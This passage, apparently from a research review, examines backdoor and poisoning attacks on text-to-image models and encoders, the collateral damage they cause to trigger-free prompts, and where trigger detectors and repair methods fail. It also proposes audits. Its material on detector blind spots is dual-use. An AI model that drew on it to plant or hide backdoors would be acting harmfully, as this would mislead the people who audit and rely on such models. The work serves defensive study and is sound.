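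One of the six methods was UCE, which Wang and colleagues used to erase triggers in T2IShield. It did the least harm, but accuracy on the surviving concepts still fell to about 67%. UCE and EvilEdit both edit the cross-attention layers, so this result is some reason to suspect that EvilEdit harms benign prompts near its trigger phrase. It isn't proof, because EvilEdit changes the weights differently and is designed to protect other concepts.

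The side effects of erasure also don't depend only on distance from the target. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that erasing one concept may harm a second more than erasing the second harms the first, even though the distance between their embeddings is the same in both directions. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, "bell cote" (a small shelter for church bells) and "projector" got worse after the erasure of any concept. If a fragile concept like these happened to be near a backdoor's target, comparing it with sturdier controls would make its fragility look like an effect of the backdoor.

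Erasing a concept can change even apparently unrelated ones. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), erasing "Van Gogh" affected pictures of churches as well as pictures in the style of Picasso, especially with two of the methods tested. Together these studies make it plausible that planting a backdoor harms nearby prompts. They don't show how much harm a given backdoor does, because a backdoor is meant to leave outputs unchanged when the trigger is absent, not to destroy a concept as erasure is.

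### Encoders that read images

Chen and Zhu also looked for the same pattern outside text encoders. They applied the Noisy Alignment attack to MoCo v2, which trains an image encoder by contrastive learning on pictures without labels or captions. The target was the lorikeet, a small parrot, and the neighbours were pictures of other birds.

Two image encoders can represent the same information in rotated spaces, so all their embeddings can differ even when nothing is wrong. Chen and Zhu therefore used Procrustes alignment, which finds the rotation that best matches two sets of points, before measuring the remaining drift. The birds had drifted more than unrelated pictures and slightly more than the lorikeets, which is consistent with the idea that the target stays in place while its surroundings move. The birds' embeddings had also collapsed into a narrow band pointing towards the target.

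But they fitted the rotation to the unrelated pictures, which minimizes the drift of those pictures. Unless they held some of those pictures out of the fit, the gap between birds and controls comes partly from the method. The test also measured only embeddings, so it doesn't show whether the encoder would mistake a sparrow for a lorikeet.

*BadRSSD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports much less disturbance from an attack on internal representations. The attack targets self-supervised diffusion models, which learn useful representations of pictures by removing noise from them. It makes the representation of a triggered picture match that of a target picture, such as a cartoon girl, and the model then draws the target. The paper argues that this threat differs from attacks on a model's output because it changes the representation itself, so a user who checks ordinary pictures sees nothing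 wrong.

Their average results on benign inputs support this. On a collection of celebrity portraits, the FID rose only from 37.9 to 41.5 as the share of poisoned training pictures went from zero to 50%. When they used the representations to classify benign pictures, accuracy differed from the clean model's by less than 1.5 points in all five tests. Part of the reason is a training term that keeps the representations spread out. Without it, the FID was 49.5 instead of 38.5. The term counteracts the kind of collapse seen around the lorikeets, so an attack on representations may not always distort the space to the same degree. But Wang and colleagues didn't test benign pictures that resemble the target, such as other cartoon girls, which is where local damage would appear.

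## Whether trigger detectors can find trigger-free corruption

Nobody appears to have run a trigger detector on benign prompts whose outputs a backdoor had damaged. Chen and Zhu measured the damage but didn't test a detector on it, and papers on detectors count every prompt without a trigger as normal. For now, any answer has to rely on how the detectors work and on some indirect evidence.

### The argument against the detectors

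A short argument suggests that trigger detectors can't find this damage:

- An input-level detector judges a prompt by comparing it with benign prompts in the same suspect model.
- Trigger-free corruption changes how that model handles some benign prompts.
- A damaged prompt is therefore either in the comparison set, where it counts as normal, or outside it, where nobody looks.

NaviT2I, SET and NDDL learn what is normal from the suspect model alone. T2IShield and GrainPS partly avoid this. Wang and colleagues gave T2IShield's distance detector a fixed threshold of 2.5, which they chose using other backdoored models. Xu and colleagues set the GrainPS threshold on a pre-trained model and corrected every score with BERT, which the attacker hasn't touched. If a backdoor changed how a model handled all its prompts, these thresholds would stay the same, so the change could set off many alarms.

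The claim that corruption changes benign prompts is well supported for Rickrolling with a black-and-white target, though not for every target. The last step of the argument is weak. Suppose a defender calibrates NaviT2I on 1,000 benign prompts with a mean score of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, giving a threshold of 2.6. If ten of those prompts ask for black-and-white pictures and the damage raises their scores to 4, the threshold rises only to about 2.66, still far below their scores. A few odd prompts are also unlikely to shift SET much, because Li and colleagues discard the most distant prompts before fixing the centre of the benign region. A subject that appears in 0.04% of captions would be missing from a calibration set of 1,000 prompts about two times in three. Whether the affected prompts are rare in the calibration set or missing from it, the detector could still flag one when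 a user typed it, provided that the damage gave it an unusual score.

Absorption is a bigger problem when the damage is widespread, as it can be with IBA. Chen and colleagues attribute IBA's poor results on benign prompts to its location in the text encoder, where it can disturb the representations of clean prompts. Several teams have tested detectors on IBA, so they may have unknowingly run them on damaged benign prompts. In that case, SET would have learned its benign region from those prompts and treated the damage as normal. T2IShield uses a fixed threshold, so it could have flagged the damage. But in the Dynamic Attention Analysis tests, its distance detector scored an AUROC of 94% and an F1 below 1% on IBA, which implies that it flagged at most about 6% of the benign prompts. T2IShield therefore missed nearly all the damage if the benign pictures in those tests were as bad as the ones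 Chen and colleagues measured, though they may have been better.

### How a damaged style word would affect the scores

A suspect model might return a colour picture when prompted for a grayscale photo of a cat. Whether a detector flags this depends on what the detector measures.

T2IShield looks for attention maps that are too similar, and there is no reason to expect a style word that has stopped working to make the other maps resemble its own. The detector also missed most triggered prompts when Rickrolling's target was a style, so it is unlikely to detect the side effects on trigger-free prompts.

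The GrainPS score would probably move in the wrong direction when a style word is damaged. GrainPS flags a word that changes an object's keys and values more than expected from BERT, whereas a damaged style word changes them too little. In a clean model, "grayscale cat" and "cat" might have a similarity of 0.80 in the cross-attention layers and 0.85 in BERT, for a score of −0.05. If "grayscale" lost its effect, the cross-attention similarity might rise to 0.98 and the score to 0.13, further above the alarm threshold of about −0.29. A second threshold at the top of the range could catch such words, but it would need testing because many harmless adjectives also change a noun very little.

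NaviT2I, the method in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation*, might or might not detect trigger-free corruption. Its score depends on the ratio of a word's effect on the activations to its effect on the prompt's embedding. If the corruption shrinks both effects equally, the ratio stays the same. If a word still shifts the embedding but barely changes the denoiser's activations, the ratio falls, and a low ratio for one word barely affects the score. Only a word that hardly moves the embedding but still changes the activations would stand out.

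SET has a better chance in principle because it measures distance from a centre, so an unusually weak reaction to disturbed attention counts as much as an unusually strong one. However, its benign region comes from random photo captions, so a prompt for a grayscale photo might lie outside that region even in a clean model.

Li and colleagues train NDDL's predictor on summaries that include no separate description of what the prompt asked for. A colour picture of a cat can develop normally but fail to match the prompt, and NDDL doesn't check for that mismatch.

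BlackMirror does check this, so it might flag a damaged prompt that detectors with internal access miss, but it would report the prompt as containing a trigger.

Even a detector that responded to the damage might not help, because its users expect an alarm to mean that a trigger is present. If T2IShield flagged a prompt with corrupted meaning but no trigger, its halving search could find nothing, leading the user to dismiss the alarm as a false positive.

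A direct test is possible because Chen and Zhu list the subjects and descriptions behind their 120 black-and-white prompts and 120 controls. An experimenter could run a detector on all 240 prompts in both the clean and the backdoored model, and check whether the scores change more for the black-and-white prompts than for the controls. For NaviT2I, the 480 runs would take about ten minutes on one graphics card.

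### Triggers without drift, and drift without triggers

The Textual Inversion attack that Chen and Zhu tested changes a single token's embedding. It has a trigger for a defender to find but causes no semantic drift in benign prompts. NaviT2I detected a personalisation backdoor almost perfectly, which suggests that detectors can do well on this family of attacks, though some attacks in the family change more than one token.

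Drift can also occur without a backdoor. If a photographer fine-tunes a text encoder on accurately captioned grayscale photos, the embeddings of grayscale prompts will move, probably by more than those of other prompts, and the pictures may get better. A trigger detector should not flag this encoder, but a measure of drift could be high. Nobody has yet shown how closely this drift would resemble the drift around a black-and-white backdoor, because Chen and Zhu's benign fine-tuning used general captions.

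Rickrolling with a black-and-white target has both a trigger and drift. If a detector catches the odd character, the defender learns that the model is unsafe, but not that a prompt for a grayscale photo of a bridge may now produce a colour image. If the defender lets the triggered prompt run and gets a black-and-white picture, they have reason to check other prompts that ask for black-and-white images. They would still need to check many prompts, since most of the damaged ones can't be recognised individually, and they could miss damage to concepts far away in embedding space, which Nightshade sometimes caused.

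### Editing out the trigger

Chen and Zhu argue in an appendix that erasing a trigger leaves the drift in place. If $f_{\text{mit}}$ is the encoder after an edit with a tool such as ReFACT or UCE, and $x$ is a prompt without the trigger, Chen and Zhu expect that

$$f_{\text{mit}}(x)\approx f_{\text{bd}}(x),$$

so the drift from the clean encoder hardly changes. They reason that the edit aims only to disable the trigger, and they give no measurements.

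UCE changes the cross-attention layers but not the text encoder, so every semantic drift score stays the same and there is no need to measure the embeddings. The images could still get better or worse, because the edited layers use those embeddings. ReFACT's effect on the scores is less clear because it changes the text encoder itself. It targets one token, but changing shared weights can also affect other prompts, which is how the backdoor did its damage.

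The T2IShield experiments can't settle this question. Wang and colleagues tested their edited models only on triggered prompts, comparing each image with one generated from the same prompt without the trigger. If the backdoored model generated the comparison image, a prompt could count as fully repaired even if both images were wrong in the same way.

Chen and Zhu propose aligning the damaged encoder with a clean one on a wide range of prompts, while keeping prompts with similar meanings close together. They don't test this either. A user who has the clean encoder and doesn't need anything from the damaged one can just switch back. Alignment is useful only if the damaged encoder has learned something worth keeping, and it then has to remove the damage without removing what the encoder learned.

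### Could a weight projection repair the drift?

OrthoPurify might reach further than trigger editing, because it changes how a layer responds to all its inputs. It removes from the fine-tuning update $\Delta W$ the hijacked directions, which form the columns of $D$. If a benign prompt produces the vector $h$ at some layer, the update changes the layer's output by $\Delta W h$ before the projection and by

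$$\Delta W\,(I-DD^{\top})\,h$$

after it, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Take an update of (3, 4) with the hijacked direction (0, 1). For a trigger with $h=(0,1)$, the projection reduces the change from 4 to 0. For a style word with $h=(0.5,0.5)$, it reduces the change from 3.5 to 1.5, and for a word with $h=(1,0)$, the change stays at 3. The projection would therefore repair a benign prompt only as far as that prompt relies on the same input directions as the trigger.

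Chen and Zhu's finding that a few directions account for most of the black-and-white drift is somewhat encouraging, but they measured directions in the encoder's internal representations, not in the inputs to a weight update. Yang and colleagues' results on vision-language models are mixed, since the projection improved ordinary captions after TrojVLM but not after VLOOD.

An experiment with the same 240 prompts could apply the projection to one copy of the black-and-white Rickrolling encoder, apply ReFACT to another, and remove an equal number of random directions from a third. For each copy, it would measure the attack success rate, how far both prompt groups drift, and how well the pictures match the prompts. A successful repair would move the black-and-white prompts back towards their original embeddings and restore the pictures, while removing random directions would not. If the projection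 lowered only the attack success rate, Chen and Zhu's objection would apply to it too.

### Comparing a model with its public original

The most direct way to look for drift is to run the same benign prompts through the suspect encoder and a clean reference model, as SEMAD does. Sometimes an auditor can check the weights first, without running any prompts. Yang and colleagues note that anyone can compare a public component with its released weights to find unauthorised changes. If the publisher says the text encoder is the original, any difference beyond rounding contradicts that claim.

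If the publisher admits to fine-tuning the encoder, the auditor faces three difficulties. One is that the target is unknown, so the auditor has to sample concepts densely. In the Nightshade results, for example, 19 of the 2,000 concepts that Shan's team checked were close enough to the poisoned one to fail at least two thirds of the time on average. An auditor who tested 200 of the 2,000 at random would miss all 19 about 14% of the time. If only one concept were damaged, the same test would miss it 90% of the time.

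Honest fine-tuning also causes drift, which is another difficulty. To see how much each concept normally moves, the auditor can fine-tune clean copies on data that fits the publisher's description. Drift in how a model handles watercolours would deserve attention if the publisher describes it as an X-ray model, but would mean little if the model is sold for watercolours. Comparing the pictures shows whether the drift does harm, but not whether an attacker caused it.

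Finally, a clean reference may not exist. Someone may have trained the model from scratch, or the public original may already contain the backdoor. The auditor can still use an independent copy of CLIP to check how well the model's pictures match the prompts. This finds concepts that the model draws badly, but clean models also draw some concepts badly.

The following audit is only an illustration, with invented settings. It assumes a clean reference and has two stages:

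- The auditor lists 2,000 objects, styles and artists and writes 40 prompts for each. Running the 80,000 prompts through both text encoders should take minutes, because it involves no image generation. The auditor then ranks the concepts by how far their drift exceeds the drift in honestly fine-tuned copies, and keeps the top 20.
- For each of the 20 concepts, the auditor writes 140 new prompts and generates a picture from each with both models, using the same random seeds. With a shared set of 140 control prompts, this makes 5,880 pictures. At three seconds per picture, they take about five hours on one graphics card.

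The second stage needs a correction for multiple tests. With the usual cut-off of 0.05, 20 tests on an undamaged model would raise one false alarm on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests, lowering it to 0.0025. The embeddings alone determine the shortlist, so the picture tests don't need a correction for the other 1,980 concepts.

Testing pictures for all 2,000 concepts would lower the cut-off to 0.000025. Chen and Zhu's black-and-white result, with $t=-3.61$ and 120 prompts per group, corresponds to a probability of about 0.0004, which is below the cut-off for 20 concepts but not for 2,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting damage of that size, an auditor would need about 140 prompts per concept in the shorter test and 240 in the longer one. The longer test would require 960,000 pictures, or about 33 days of generation, not counting the controls.

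These figures depend on the prompts being independent, so 140 different subjects would be better than a few subjects reworded many times. The audit would miss damage from an attack such as EvilEdit, which leaves the text encoder unchanged. All 2,000 concepts would have zero drift in the first stage, and the auditor would have no basis for a shortlist.

### Starting from the suspected target

Model-level methods that run on clean inputs could shorten the search by suggesting a target. An auditor could look up the concepts nearest to the embedding that AMDET recovers and test those first. AMDET also loads a clean reference encoder and 4,000 ordinary prompts, which are most of what a drift audit needs. Its search compares the two encoders only on prompts with the extra vector, but comparing them on the unaltered prompts would give the semantic drift score with almost no extra computation.

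The clearest evidence of trigger-free corruption comes from the style version of Rickrolling, but Wang and colleagues didn't design AMDET for backdoors of that kind. Also, few of the 4,000 ordinary prompts would be about any one target.

HalluProbe comes closer, because it detects an effect of the backdoor on a model's output when there is no trigger, and it identifies the word involved. But a high score doesn't show that the model's everyday answers are wrong, because clear images usually mask the preference that Guo and colleagues measure. If the word were "dog", an auditor could check for wrong answers by showing the model and the original clear pictures of wolves, foxes and cats, and comparing how often each called them dogs.

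HalluProbe also looks for a target that appears too often. In the black-and-white experiment, the target appeared too rarely, and a similar drop in a vision-language model would not raise HalluProbe's score.
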